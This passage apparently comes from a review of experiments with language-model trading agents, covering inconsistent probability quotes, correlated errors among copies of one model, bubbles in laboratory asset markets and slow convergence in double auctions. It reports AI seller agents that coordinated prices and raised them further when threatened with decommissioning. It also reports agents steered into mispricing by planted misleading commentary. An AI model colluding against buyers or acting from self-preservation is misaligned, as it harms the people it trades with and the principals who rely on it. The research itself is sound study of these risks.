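To see how much of the problem came from using different models, Kotawala replaced the four models with four fresh runs of Claude Haiku 4.5. Between 22% and 60% of the average distance remained, depending on the logical rule. For outcomes whose probabilities had to add up to 1, the average distance was 0.058, compared with 0.118 for the four models. With the randomness in the models' answers turned off, distances still averaged between 0.025 and 0.096, so Kotawala concludes that random variation was not the cause. Gaps remained with a shared model even though these runs had no separate customers writing instructions in different styles.

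Better models also reduced the average distance on the Polymarket sets. When Kotawala reran the test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the distance fell by 39%, from 0.118 to 0.072, but the share of inconsistent sets rose slightly, from 94% to 97.8%. Kotawala had turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning to keep the comparison fair. Given how much reasoning helped in Filbry and colleagues' tests of updating, this rerun may overstate the inconsistency of agents that reason before they quote.

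Random assignment is also only a rough approximation of how a working agent operates. In a small test with 20 questions, Kotawala had a planner model choose the specialists and write their instructions. The average distance was 0.113, about half what random assignment gave on the same questions, but all 20 sets were still inconsistent.

### Correcting the quotes

The obvious fixes are to give the models more information or to ask another model to tidy up. Kotawala tried several of them on questions with multiple outcomes:

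- Giving each specialist web search results raised the average distance from 0.260 to 0.283.
- Telling the specialists about the full list of outcomes brought the average down to 0.066, but more than half of the sets still had distances above 0.05, and 5 of 30 got worse.
- Asking another language model to reconcile the answers cut the average from 0.214 to 0.028. It still left 15% of sets above 0.05 and made 7 of 100 worse.

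In a separate test on 20 sets, the specialists saw the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1 and one another's first answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but every set remained inconsistent. A reasoning model that could consult the specialists repeatedly before submitting its quotes produced no inconsistent sets in 200, but it needed nearly seven calls per outcome.

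Kotawala's own repair uses ordinary software instead. It replaces the quotes with the nearest consistent ones, an operation called projection. If the probabilities have to add up to 1, the software subtracts an equal share of any excess from every quote. The four specialists' probabilities add up to 2.50, which is 1.50 too high, so each one falls by 37.5 percentage points. If a quote would become negative, the software sets it to zero and adjusts the others further. The rules for "and" and "or" contain several limits at once, so the software corrects for each limit in turn and repeats the cycle until the quotes satisfy them all. A repair takes about a millisecond and requires no further calls to a model.

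Projection also improves accuracy over the set as a whole. For example, quotes of 0.60 for a cut and 0.50 for no cut become 0.55 and 0.45. The sum of their squared errors falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the Federal Reserve cuts rates, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. In both cases, the improvement equals the squared distance between the old and new quotes. Individual quotes can still get worse: if a cut happens, 0.55 is a worse forecast of it than 0.60, although the better forecast of no cut more than makes up for this. Such losses on individual quotes may help explain why Paleka and colleagues' repair made forecasts of the original questions worse.

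The guarantee also assumes that the outcomes follow the logical rule. For "A or B", Kotawala found that the average Brier score was slightly worse after projection, though the difference was not statistically significant. Kotawala attributes this to a few sets whose recorded outcomes broke the rule. Likewise, a bookmaker's profit that looked certain can become a loss if a platform settles "A or B" as no after settling A as yes, perhaps because the small print differs.

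Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison with prompting is not quite fair, because the software receives the logical rules in a form it can use directly, whereas the models have to work them out from the text. The software suits an agent whose planner records how its questions are related. If an agent plans in free-form text, somebody would first have to extract the relations. Even then, finding every inconsistency is hard. Dragonevskiy notes that testing whether a large collection of related prices is fully consistent belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method, although software can quickly check groups of two or three contracts.

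### From quotes to money

Kotawala also estimates how much the inconsistencies would cost someone who bet on the agent's advice. The bettor divides a sum among the contracts in a set in proportion to the quoted probabilities, and each bet is scored by the natural logarithm of the share placed on the winning contract. Over 1,770 settled bets, projecting the quotes first raised the score by an average of 0.115 nats (units of the natural logarithm), equivalent to about 12% more money per bet.

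This gain depends on how often favourites win, so a bookmaker could not have taken it for certain. Projection makes the bettor back favourites more heavily. Suppose the four specialists quoted 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50 (Kotawala gives only the sum). Without projection, the bettor would put 36% on the first outcome and 20% on each of the last two. With projection, those shares would be 52.5% and 12.5%. The bettor would then receive 46% more if the favourite won, but 37.5% less if one of the last two did.

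Projection added almost nothing for bettors who corrected the quotes themselves. The 0.115 includes bets without exactly one winning contract, which Kotawala counts as zero. On the 1,252 bets that had one, the gain was 0.168 nats for the proportional bettor, but only 0.006 for bettors who turned the quotes into consistent probabilities before choosing their stakes. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.006 runs from −0.003 to 0.017, which includes zero. With the newer models' quotes, the proportional bettor gained 0.107 nats on the Polymarket sets, but with an interval from −0.12 to 0.36.

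All the bets in these studies are calculations, and nobody placed an order. A model that states a probability of 0.60 has not agreed to buy at 60 cents, but the arbitrage metric assumes a market maker that must always trade. A bookmaker would also have to find related contracts that the agent was willing to trade, and trade them before the agent changed its quotes.

Even a modest spread would remove much of the profit. The median distance in Kotawala's newer-model test was 0.042, which for an event with four outcomes means prices that sum to about 8.4 cents more or less than $1. An agent that kept a margin of 2 cents on every contract would leave the bookmaker only 0.4 cents, which a small trading fee would eliminate. The bookmaker could still profit from larger errors, since about a quarter of the sets had distances above 0.10, and with four outcomes the same margin would leave at least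 12 cents.

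## Experiments that vary what the agents share

Asking models for prices can show how often their quotes conflict, but not whether agents that share a model, a developer or an environment make the same mistakes when they trade. To find that out, an experimenter has to know the right answers and change one shared factor at a time. Most experiments so far meet only part of this standard, and hardly any include a trader who is trying to profit.

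### A market of identical agents

Begin and colleagues built an LMSR market for copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The agents bet on which of two answers to a question was right. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. Ten agents started with $100 each and traded one at a time in random order, for three rounds per question. Each agent saw the current prices, named the answer it believed and stated its confidence. Ordinary software then placed the bet. If the agent's confidence was above the price, it spent a share of the agent's money equal to the difference.

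The agents nearly always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, so the first few could move the price a long way. Suppose the market opens at 50 cents with b = 100, and the first three agents all pick the same wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95. The first agent spends $45 and lifts the price to 68 cents, the second spends $27 and lifts it to 76, and the third spends $19 and lifts it to 80. A fourth agent that knew the right answer could buy it for 20 cents, but another copy of the same model would probably make the same mistake. Begin and colleagues did not test other values of b. With b = 1,000, the first agent's $45 would have moved the price only to 52 cents.

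The errors of honest agents in these markets had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If ten agents were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, but the market was right on about 68% of the questions. Accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% whether the market had 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents.

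Begin and colleagues go further and say that the ten-agent market, at 67.6%, does worse than a single agent, at 70.2%. Their data do not establish this, because the market's 95% confidence interval, 62.4% to 72.8%, includes the single agent's score. They also describe the 67.6% as the result for ten honest agents, but their table of adversarial markets gives the same figure for nine honest agents and one adversary. Two other sets of runs with ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%. It is safer to conclude that using ten agents brought no measurable gain.

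The average correlation of 0.68 for copies of one model comes from separate runs in which agents answered alone. The correlation varied widely between models: 0.83 for Mistral 7B, 0.68 for GLM-4 9B, 0.61 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.59 for Llama. Developers have long since replaced all four. Llama's correlation was 0.59 or 0.65 when its copies answered alone and between 0.60 and 0.70 in markets, so it is unclear whether seeing the same price makes the agents' errors more alike.

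### Why copies make the same mistakes

Two copies of a model that receive the same question differ only in the random choices they make while generating text. The correlation between copies therefore depends on how often those choices change the answer. Begin and colleagues tested which stage of training makes this rarer. Developers usually first train a model to imitate example answers. In preference training, they then show it pairs of answers and make the one that raters preferred more probable. The researchers compared models that developers had released in both states, before and after a form of preference training called direct preference optimization:

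| Model | Error correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton pair shows the largest increase but is the least reliable, because the model did little better than guessing before preference training, and random guesses are uncorrelated regardless of training. The Tülu models, from the Allen Institute for AI, do not have this problem. A further training stage, which rewarded the smaller Tülu model for answers that software could verify, raised its correlation only from 0.80 to 0.83, which is within the margin of error.

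This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model answer more alike. Begin and colleagues conclude more broadly that markets become more monocultural as language models become more aligned. But they compared copies of one model, so the result doesn't show whether preference training also makes different companies' models more alike.

Under the variance formula, better accuracy can still outweigh a higher correlation. Suppose the price of an answer equals the share of a very large crowd of copies that picks it. If the agents have error rate e and correlation ρ, the average squared error of this price is e² + ρe(1 − e). By this formula, preference training raised the squared error from 0.255 to 0.288 for the smaller Tülu model and lowered it from 0.204 to 0.176 for the larger one. A constant price of 50% would have a squared error of 0.25.

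### Adversaries that were not after money

A shared error should attract traders who bet against it for profit. The hostile agents that Begin and colleagues added to their market had a different goal, because the prompt told them to identify the true answer and bet against it. An agent that did this successfully would buy contracts that pay nothing. If it staked 45% of its money on each of five such bets in a row, it would have about $5 of its $100 left. A market with one honest agent and nine adversaries still got 59.6% of the questions right, possibly because the adversaries lost their money this way. When the same mix of agents debated instead of trading, no agent could run out of money, and accuracy fell to 44.0%.

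Begin and colleagues also report that the cost of overturning a confident price in an LMSR market deters adversaries from betting. With two honest agents and eight adversaries that always bet, the market was right 55.2% of the time. This rose to 77.2% when the adversaries could choose not to bet.

The adversaries held back because the researchers had programmed the software to skip an adversary's bet whenever the true answer cost more than 65 cents, which happened on about 45% of its turns. A real trader would need to know the answer already to follow this rule.

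The rule also blocks mainly harmful bets. When the honest agents are right, the true answer becomes expensive and the adversaries have to stop. When the honest agents are wrong, the adversaries usually share the mistake because they run on the same model. Betting against the answer they believe is true then means buying the right one, which the rule allows. This could explain how a market with eight adversaries beat a single honest agent, which scored 70.2%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the cost of moving the price would deter a trader who wanted to profit from the crowd's errors.

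### Sellers on one model or two

A shared model might also help sellers keep prices high. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market in which five sellers valued each lot at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100. Language models played all ten roles, and the sellers could message one another. In each of 30 rounds, the exchange matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the price of each trade midway between the two. The researchers took $90 as the competitive price.

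| Sellers | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Five on GPT-4.1 | $91.44 (89.57 to 93.22) | $603 (474 to 746) |
| Three on GPT-4.1, two on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 (87.82 to 90.97) | $638 (452 to 812) |
| Five on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 (86.33 to 90.97) | $536 (463 to 613) |

GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude sellers, according to another language model's scores of their written reasoning, but their intervals for price and profit overlap. The expected price in the mixed group was about $90.30 if each seller behaved as it did in groups running only its own model. The actual price was less than $1 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

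In the mixed sessions, the sellers' asks differed more from one another during the first ten rounds. An intermediary could not exploit these differences because everyone used the same order book. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) also compared markets with one model and with several, and found that prices were generally close to fundamental value.

### A shared developer

Ross and colleagues tested whether different models from the same developer trade alike. They gave seven models 64 market descriptions that differed in the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. For each model, they averaged five answers per description and removed the part of its trades that the gap could explain. They then correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

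Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. A shared developer made no significant difference (p = 0.28 with MMLU-Pro and 0.39 with Chatbot Arena).

These p-values cannot rule out a developer effect. The paper lists eight models for its panel experiments, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If the seven came from this list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a developer, so one unusual pair could hide a real effect or create a false one. Each model also appears in six pairs. A model that trades erratically lowers all six correlations, so the 21 pairs provide much less information than 21 independent observations.

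The overlap makes the capability result less certain too, and so does the difficulty of ranking the models. For example, GPT-5.4-nano has the second-lowest MMLU-Pro score on the paper's list but the third-highest Chatbot Arena rating. A weak model may also correlate poorly with the others just because more of its trading is random.

Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures. But each of the 21 pairs contained two different models, so the panel cannot show how much a firm would gain by replacing copies of one model with a mixture. At most, it suggests that a second model from the same company may add as much variety as one from a competitor.

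The correlations also measure agreement, which isn't necessarily error. If two models both buy after an analyst's favourable report, their trades count as correlated even if the report is right. The panel's figures imply an average correlation of about 0.48, since the variance was 0.021 for a single model and adding models could not reduce it below 0.010. A third party can't tell from this whether the models' shared response is a mistake.

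*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the errors of more than 350 models, though on test questions rather than trades. As Ross and colleagues summarise the results, models agreed on about 60% of wrong answers, and shared architectures drove the agreement. If each question had three wrong options, models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. A company often builds several models on one architecture, so the result suggests a developer effect that a panel of seven models could easily be too small to show.

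According to Begin and colleagues, Kim and colleagues also found that more capable models made more correlated errors, which supports the panel's other result. But the study was observational, so it cannot separate the effect of a developer's methods from the effect of everything else its models have in common.

In *AI and Financial Fragility*, McClellan (2025) examined the use of generative AI to predict stock prices. Wang and Saxena (2026) cite it in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* as evidence that the predictions of eight language models move together. A proper test of the developer's effect would need many models from each company, with similar capabilities across companies, trading on the same information.

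### Shared information

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one asset. They set its fundamental value at $100, raised it to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and lowered it to $90 after two-thirds. The agents saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the value. They traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The researchers measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the fundamental value.

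Tracking error fell as language models replaced the noise traders, and it was lowest when every trader was a language model. This held for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, each in separate markets. The agents' agreement reduced the error because they agreed on roughly the right value.

The models differed in how strongly they reacted to a wrong price. For each dollar that the price was below the fundamental value, Gemini agents bought about 1.5 more units and Sonnet agents about 1.15. In markets without noise traders, the tracking error was $1.33 for Gemini and $2.10 for Sonnet, although Gemini has the lowest MMLU-Pro score of the three models and Sonnet the highest.

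The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, language models still tracked the fundamental value better than noise traders did. In other runs, all eight comments claimed that the displayed estimate of the value was 25–30% too high. Tracking error then rose with the share of language models. In markets without noise traders, it reached five to seven times the error of a market with only noise traders.

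Suppose the fundamental value has just risen to $120 while the price is still $100. An agent that trusts the displayed estimate will buy, but one that adjusts the estimate to fit the misleading comments will lower it to between $92 and $96 and sell. With generic comments, every order moved the price towards the fundamental value. With misleading comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did. Adding more agents made the price less accurate because they all read the same comments.

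A trader who knew the asset's fundamental value could have bought from these agents at prices far below it, but the simulation included no such trader. The profit would have depended on when the price recovered. The misleading comments continued in every round, and the asset had no settlement date on which it would pay its fundamental value.

It is also hard to tell whether the comments persuaded the agents. The comments criticised the estimate and instructed the agents to trade on the lower value, so the agents may have partly been following instructions. Each market used only one language model. All three models performed much worse with the misleading comments, which suggests that a mixture would too, but Ross and colleagues did not test one.

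In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song varied shared information more gradually. The agents retrieved documents before trading cryptocurrencies on recorded minute-by-minute prices. All of them saw the same market data, had the same risk limits and could not communicate. As the share of documents they had in common rose from none to all, the average correlation between their actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. That increase would reduce the effective number of independent agents in a group of ten from about 7.4 to about 2.1.

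The agents' individual profits did not systematically improve as they shared more documents. The experiment used recorded prices, so it cannot show how far the agents' orders would have moved a real market. But it isolates the effect of the documents better than the commentary experiment, because it changed how many documents the agents shared without planting a false claim.

Agents can also share an environment by starting with identical portfolios. Those in the Ross simulation did, so they tended to run out of cash or stock at similar moments. Ross and colleagues say this was the main reason, apart from the model, that the agents' trades were correlated. Real customers have different portfolios, which should make their agents' trades less alike.

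### Shared prompts

*Do LLM Trading Agents Herd?* (Apte, 2026) tested shared prompts in a simulated market under stress. According to Wang and Saxena, it found that shared prompts concentrate the agents' actions. Concentrated orders can move a price without making it wrong, so this finding alone does not show that a third party could profit.

Agrawal and colleagues changed prices in their metals market by giving every seller the same message. In some sessions, they added a message from the chief executive to each seller's prompt, threatening to decommission the agent if its profit margins were too low. The average trade price rose from a baseline of $90.52 to $96.26. When they instead warned the sellers that a regulator was monitoring their messages, the average fell below the baseline to $86.24. The two messages led to prices about $10 apart, while the prices for GPT-4.1 and Claude sellers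 differed by less than $3.

The experiment changed the instruction for all the sellers at once, so it shows the effect of the instruction's content but not the effect of sharing it. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to pressure only some of the sellers.

Agents that read the same text can act alike without copying one another. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on private information rather than market trends, and made more rational decisions than people do. This should reduce herding when each agent has different information, but it would not stop them from making the same mistake when all of them receive the same misleading report.

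### Diversity as a remedy

If agents make the same mistakes because of what they share, a market operator or a firm with many agents could try to make them less alike. Begin and colleagues tried this by giving copies of Llama different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the generated text is) or different roles, such as sceptic, Bayesian or domain expert. They also measured the correlation between different models.

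| Ten honest agents | Error correlation | Effective number | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, role and temperature | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70.4% ± 5.9 |
| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66.0% ± 3.5 |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.1 | 73.2% ± 5.2 |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | not reported |

Giving the agents different roles reduced the correlation nearly as much as using different models did, which suggests that identical prompts cause part of the correlation between copies. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, so the experiment does not show that any of these changes improved the market's prices.

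Raising every agent's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely changed the accuracy of the individual agents. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 61.9%, because the extra randomness also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

Using different models helps less if a market contains only two. The 2.2 in the table applies when every pair of agents runs on different models. In a group of five Llama and five Qwen agents, 20 of the 45 pairs share a model. With the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, the average correlation over all pairs would be about 0.49, so the ten agents would be worth about 1.9 independent ones.

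Mixing models also doesn't help when all of them make the same mistake. Wang and Saxena measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded a stock after a fake negative headline, then simulated a market of agents that followed those decisions. The market crashed in 87% to 93% of runs when all 200 agents used a single model, and in 92% when the agents were divided among the three models, because all three sold their whole position.

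Giving the agents different investor personas worked better, but it did not prevent crashes when there were more agents. Wang and Saxena assigned the agents to five types, including a momentum trader, a value investor and a buy-and-hold saver. The DeepSeek agents then chose to sell in 67% of their answers to the headline, compared with 100% without personas. The market crashed in 4% of runs with 200 of these agents and in every run with 400.

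The personas also introduced a fault. Without them, Luna did not sell in response to falling prices, but Luna agents given a momentum-trader persona did. With personas, 400 Luna agents turned a 9.2% crash that began elsewhere into a 12.7% crash. A firm that varies its agents' instructions therefore has to check what each new instruction makes them do, as well as how much their answers differ.

It may also be hard to tell how diverse a group of agents is. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), managers from four model families delegated research to sub-agents, which ran on the same models for all four families. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced about 60% of the sub-agents' recorded turns. Someone who counted only the managers' models would overlook this shared source of errors.

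Diversity has a cost for a principal who owns several agents, because agents that make different mistakes also disagree more. If each agent's error has a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two agents' estimates has a standard deviation of 30√(2(1 − ρ)) points, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Going from copies of one model (ρ = 0.68) to different models (ρ = 0.40) raises this from 24 points to 33, which gives an intermediary more to gain from trading between the agents. It also lowers the error of a large group's average from about 25 points to 19, which leaves a better-informed trader less to gain. In Kotawala's tests, mixing four models likewise made quotes less consistent than mixing four runs of one. A principal can avoid most of this cost by merging the agents' estimates before trading.

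In the table below, "not tested" marks effects that none of these experiments measured.

| What the agents share | Effect on agreement | Effect on prices | Room for a third party's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 across models | No measurable gain in accuracy from adding copies; accuracy of mixed prediction markets not tested | Not tested, since the adversaries were not trying to make money |
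| Developer | No significant effect in 21 pairs, which were too few to rule one out | Not tested | Not tested |
| Documents or commentary | Correlation of actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41 with shared documents | Misleading commentary raised tracking error to five to seven times the baseline | Large mispricing, but no informed trader took part |
| Prompt | Shared prompts concentrated actions | Pressure on all sellers raised the trade price from $90.52 to $96.26; shared and separate prompts not compared | Not tested |

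## Prices in experimental markets where language models trade

Human prices from the same market provide a baseline for judging how badly a group of agents misprices something. Economists have collected such prices for decades, using two laboratory designs. People regularly push the price of an asset far above its value in one design, but get close to the right price within a few rounds in the other.

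### The two designs

Smith, Suchanek and Williams introduced the first design in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988). People trade shares that pay random dividends for a fixed number of periods, and everyone knows the odds of each dividend. A share's fundamental value is the average dividend times the number of periods left. For example, a share that pays 24 cents on average in each of 15 periods is worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents before the last dividend. Traders can calculate this value, but prices often climb well above it and then crash.

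Some later versions keep the share's value constant. Each share pays 0.4 or 1.0 units of cash per period with equal probability, cash earns 5% interest, and the experimenter buys back every share for 14 units at the end. The average dividend, 0.7, is 5% of 14, so a share is worth 14 units throughout.

The second design, from Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), is a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. Each of 11 buyers has a private maximum price and each of 11 sellers a private minimum price, with both sets running from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps. The competitive price is $2.00, because six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade at that price. Traders see only their own limits, so none of them knows the competitive price, but Smith's traders still averaged $2.02 by the third round.

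### Asset markets: bubbles in some, none in others

Henning and colleagues ran the constant-value market with six models that developers have since replaced, and ran 19 markets with people. In each model market, 20 copies of one model traded for 30 periods. Measured by root mean squared error, prices in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet markets were about 0.7 units from the asset's value of 14, while the average price in the human markets was about 21 units away. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and crash, GPT-3.5's prices rose without crashing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering. Henning and colleagues concluded that language models do not replicate human traders and should not stand in for them in experiments.

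Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used almost the same market, with 14 models, 20 copies per market and 20 periods. On average, prices rose above 14 in the early periods and then fell back, as they do with people. The average hides large differences, since six of the models stayed within about 0.6 units of 14. Two models appear in both studies:

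| Typical distance from the value of 14 | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Most accurate model | 0.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.03 (DeepSeek V3) |
| Least accurate model | 5.1 (GPT-3.5) | 10.7 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found both patterns in one study. Their agents do not trade. Six agents forecast the next price for 50 periods, and a formula turns their average forecast into the current price:

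price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset is worth 60, and that is its price if everyone forecasts 60. But if everyone keeps forecasting 100, the price is about 98, and each agent earns 1,204 of a possible 1,300 points for accuracy. An agent that correctly values the asset at 60 earns nothing while the price is near 98.

Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price that stays above 300 for at least three periods. Five of the six human groups tested earlier produced one. Of the 15 models, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and the small reasoning model OLMO-Think produced bubbles in every run, and Qwen3-32B did in 40% of runs. Prices stayed at or very near 60 in the markets with GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. The other seven models produced no bubbles, but at least 79% of their agents made biased forecasts.

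Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) is harder to compare with these because it assigns strategies to its agents. If an experimenter tells an agent to follow trends and it does, any resulting bubble is partly due to that instruction. Such a market can show how strategies interact, but not which ones a model would adopt on its own.

### How the agents in bubbles behave

Ouyang and Sui also asked their agents to forecast prices. After a 10% rise in one period, the agents forecast a further rise of about 4% to 6% over the next ten periods, depending on the statistical controls. Older price changes had less influence on their forecasts. The agents acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do.

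Extrapolating can be reasonable early in a rise, since the price may keep rising for a while. Near the peak of a bubble it is a mistake, because a ten-period forecast extends the rise past the point where the price turns. The estimates pool all the models. Ouyang and Sui say the pattern appears in every model, but agents in a market where the price stays at 14 have no trend to extrapolate.

Trading volume was higher when the agents' forecasts differed more, with about 217 more units of cash changing hands per period for each one-unit increase in the forecasts' standard deviation. All agents traded through the same auction at one price per period, so no intermediary could have profited from their disagreement.

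The agents were also about four percentage points more likely to sell when the price was above what they had paid. In people, this habit is called the disposition effect. It should slow a bubble slightly, since a rising price puts more agents in profit and so makes them more likely to sell.

Many agents seemed to know that they were paying too much. Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score the agents' written reasoning for 20 patterns from the literature on bubbles. When the price was above 14, the pattern that increased most was acknowledging the overvaluation but planning to resell to someone else. Telling such agents the correct value may therefore not change what they pay, which matters to anyone hoping to trade against them.

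### Testing the explanations

Newer models do better in some comparisons. In Ouyang and Sui's market, Llama 3.1 70B missed the value by 10.7 units and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, by 0.2. But in the forecasting market, o3 produced bubbles and the older GPT-4o mini did not, even though GPT-4o mini was one of the two least accurate models in Ouyang and Sui's study. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling capability, which can extrapolate a trend but do not settle on the value. Their best evidence is an experiment in which a single model, Qwen3-14B, produced bubbles with its reasoning turned on and none with it turned off.

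**Recognising the experiment.** A model may give the textbook answer because its training data describes these markets. When Saxena and colleagues asked the models directly, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the original experiment. This could help explain why two of them priced the asset correctly, but o3 also identified it and still produced a bubble every time.

Stating a share's value in the prompt did not keep prices in line with it in Ouyang and Sui's market. Their prompt says that a share is worth exactly 14 at all times, while the prompt that Henning and colleagues used gives the dividends, the interest rate and the final payment of 14, and leaves the agent to work out the rest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did much worse in Ouyang and Sui's market. Some models also don't need to be told the value, as Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 from the dividend and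 the interest rate. The misleading commentary in Ross and colleagues' simulation showed that a stated value helps only if agents trust it.

Instructions in other parts of the prompt can clearly move prices. Ouyang and Sui told every agent in a market either to follow a particular habit or to avoid it. The average price appears to have been 17.0 without extra instructions, 22.3 when they encouraged agents to chase momentum, and 15.4 when they discouraged it. Telling agents to rely on the fundamental value instead of past prices lowered it to 14.7. However, the paper's text describes some of these figures as changes in the reasoning scores. The instructions were strong and aimed directly at the habit, so the results do not show that the milder differences between the two studies' prompts caused the gap for GPT-4o.

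**Market rules.** Henning and colleagues only accepted orders within a set range, which for their human traders was 20% either side of the last price. Ouyang and Sui's published prompt has no such limit. A 20% limit slows a bubble but does not prevent it. If prices are whole numbers, the price could still rise from 14 to 31 in five periods. Rules can also hide mispricing. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), 15 agents traded in a market that already held many standing orders, which kept the price from moving far. According to the paper, small price movements in such a market do not show that the agents priced the asset correctly.

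Whether a bubble forms depends partly on chance. Saxena and colleagues ran a market with six different models 50 times, changing only the random seed. A bubble formed in 52% of the runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles on their own. At that rate, a set of three runs would contain no bubble about one time in nine. Henning and colleagues ran a mixed market three times and saw one bubble. A few runs with large bubbles can also account for most of an average of squared errors.

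None of these explanations accounts for the different results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiments differed in their rules, prompts and number of periods, and chance may also have contributed. Nobody has rerun the market changing one factor at a time, so knowing which model is trading is still little help in predicting how it will price an asset in a new market.

### Double auctions: slow or no convergence

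People do well in Smith's double auction, so a failure there is easier to blame on the agents. Jia and Yuan reran it with 22 ChatGPT-4 agents in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024) and found that prices did not converge on the competitive level. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tried again with three newer models, 11 buyers and 11 sellers, five rounds and ten runs per model. Each entry in the table gives the first round and then the fifth:

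| Traders | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Trades per round | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | $1.80, $2.03 | 24 cents, 7 cents | 5, 6 | not given |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $2.33, $2.13 | 55 cents, 23 cents | 5.5, 6.2 | 79%, 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.00, $1.82 | 40 cents, 31 cents | 2.6, 3.5 | 47%, 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94, $2.24 | 49 cents, 56 cents | 5.4, 4.1 | 83%, 72% |

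The last column compares the agents' total profit with the $7.50 they could have made if the right six pairs had traded. Only GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model, moved steadily towards the competitive price. Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare model sizes and warn against reading much into this result. The human figures come from a single session, so another group of people might have done somewhat better or worse.

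The agents' bargaining style explains much of the failure. Most agents improved on the best standing offer one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted the other side's price until the gap had almost closed, while Gemini agents accepted it with gaps of about 50 cents remaining. A round lasted at most 300 turns. If a bid and an ask start $1 apart and close by a cent per turn, one trade takes about 100 turns, so a round has time for about three. GPT-5.4 agents averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round.

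Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds would probably have produced more trades, but they argue that slow convergence is itself a drawback because prices are less informative until they converge.

### What these faults would be worth to an outsider

None of these studies let in an outside trader who was looking for faults, so any profit has to be estimated from the prices.

Suppose an outsider in the double auction knew that the competitive price was $2.00 and could buy at every trade price below it and sell at every trade price above it. If prices are roughly normally distributed around $2.00, the outsider's average gain per unit would be about 0.8 times the typical distance of prices from $2.00. In the fifth round, that gain would be 45 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, 25 with GPT-5.4, 19 with GPT-5.4-mini and 6 with people.

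These figures are upper limits. All the traders share one order book, so the outsider can't buy and sell at a profit in the same instant. It has to hold a unit and wait for a better price. Its own orders would also change what the agents do next.

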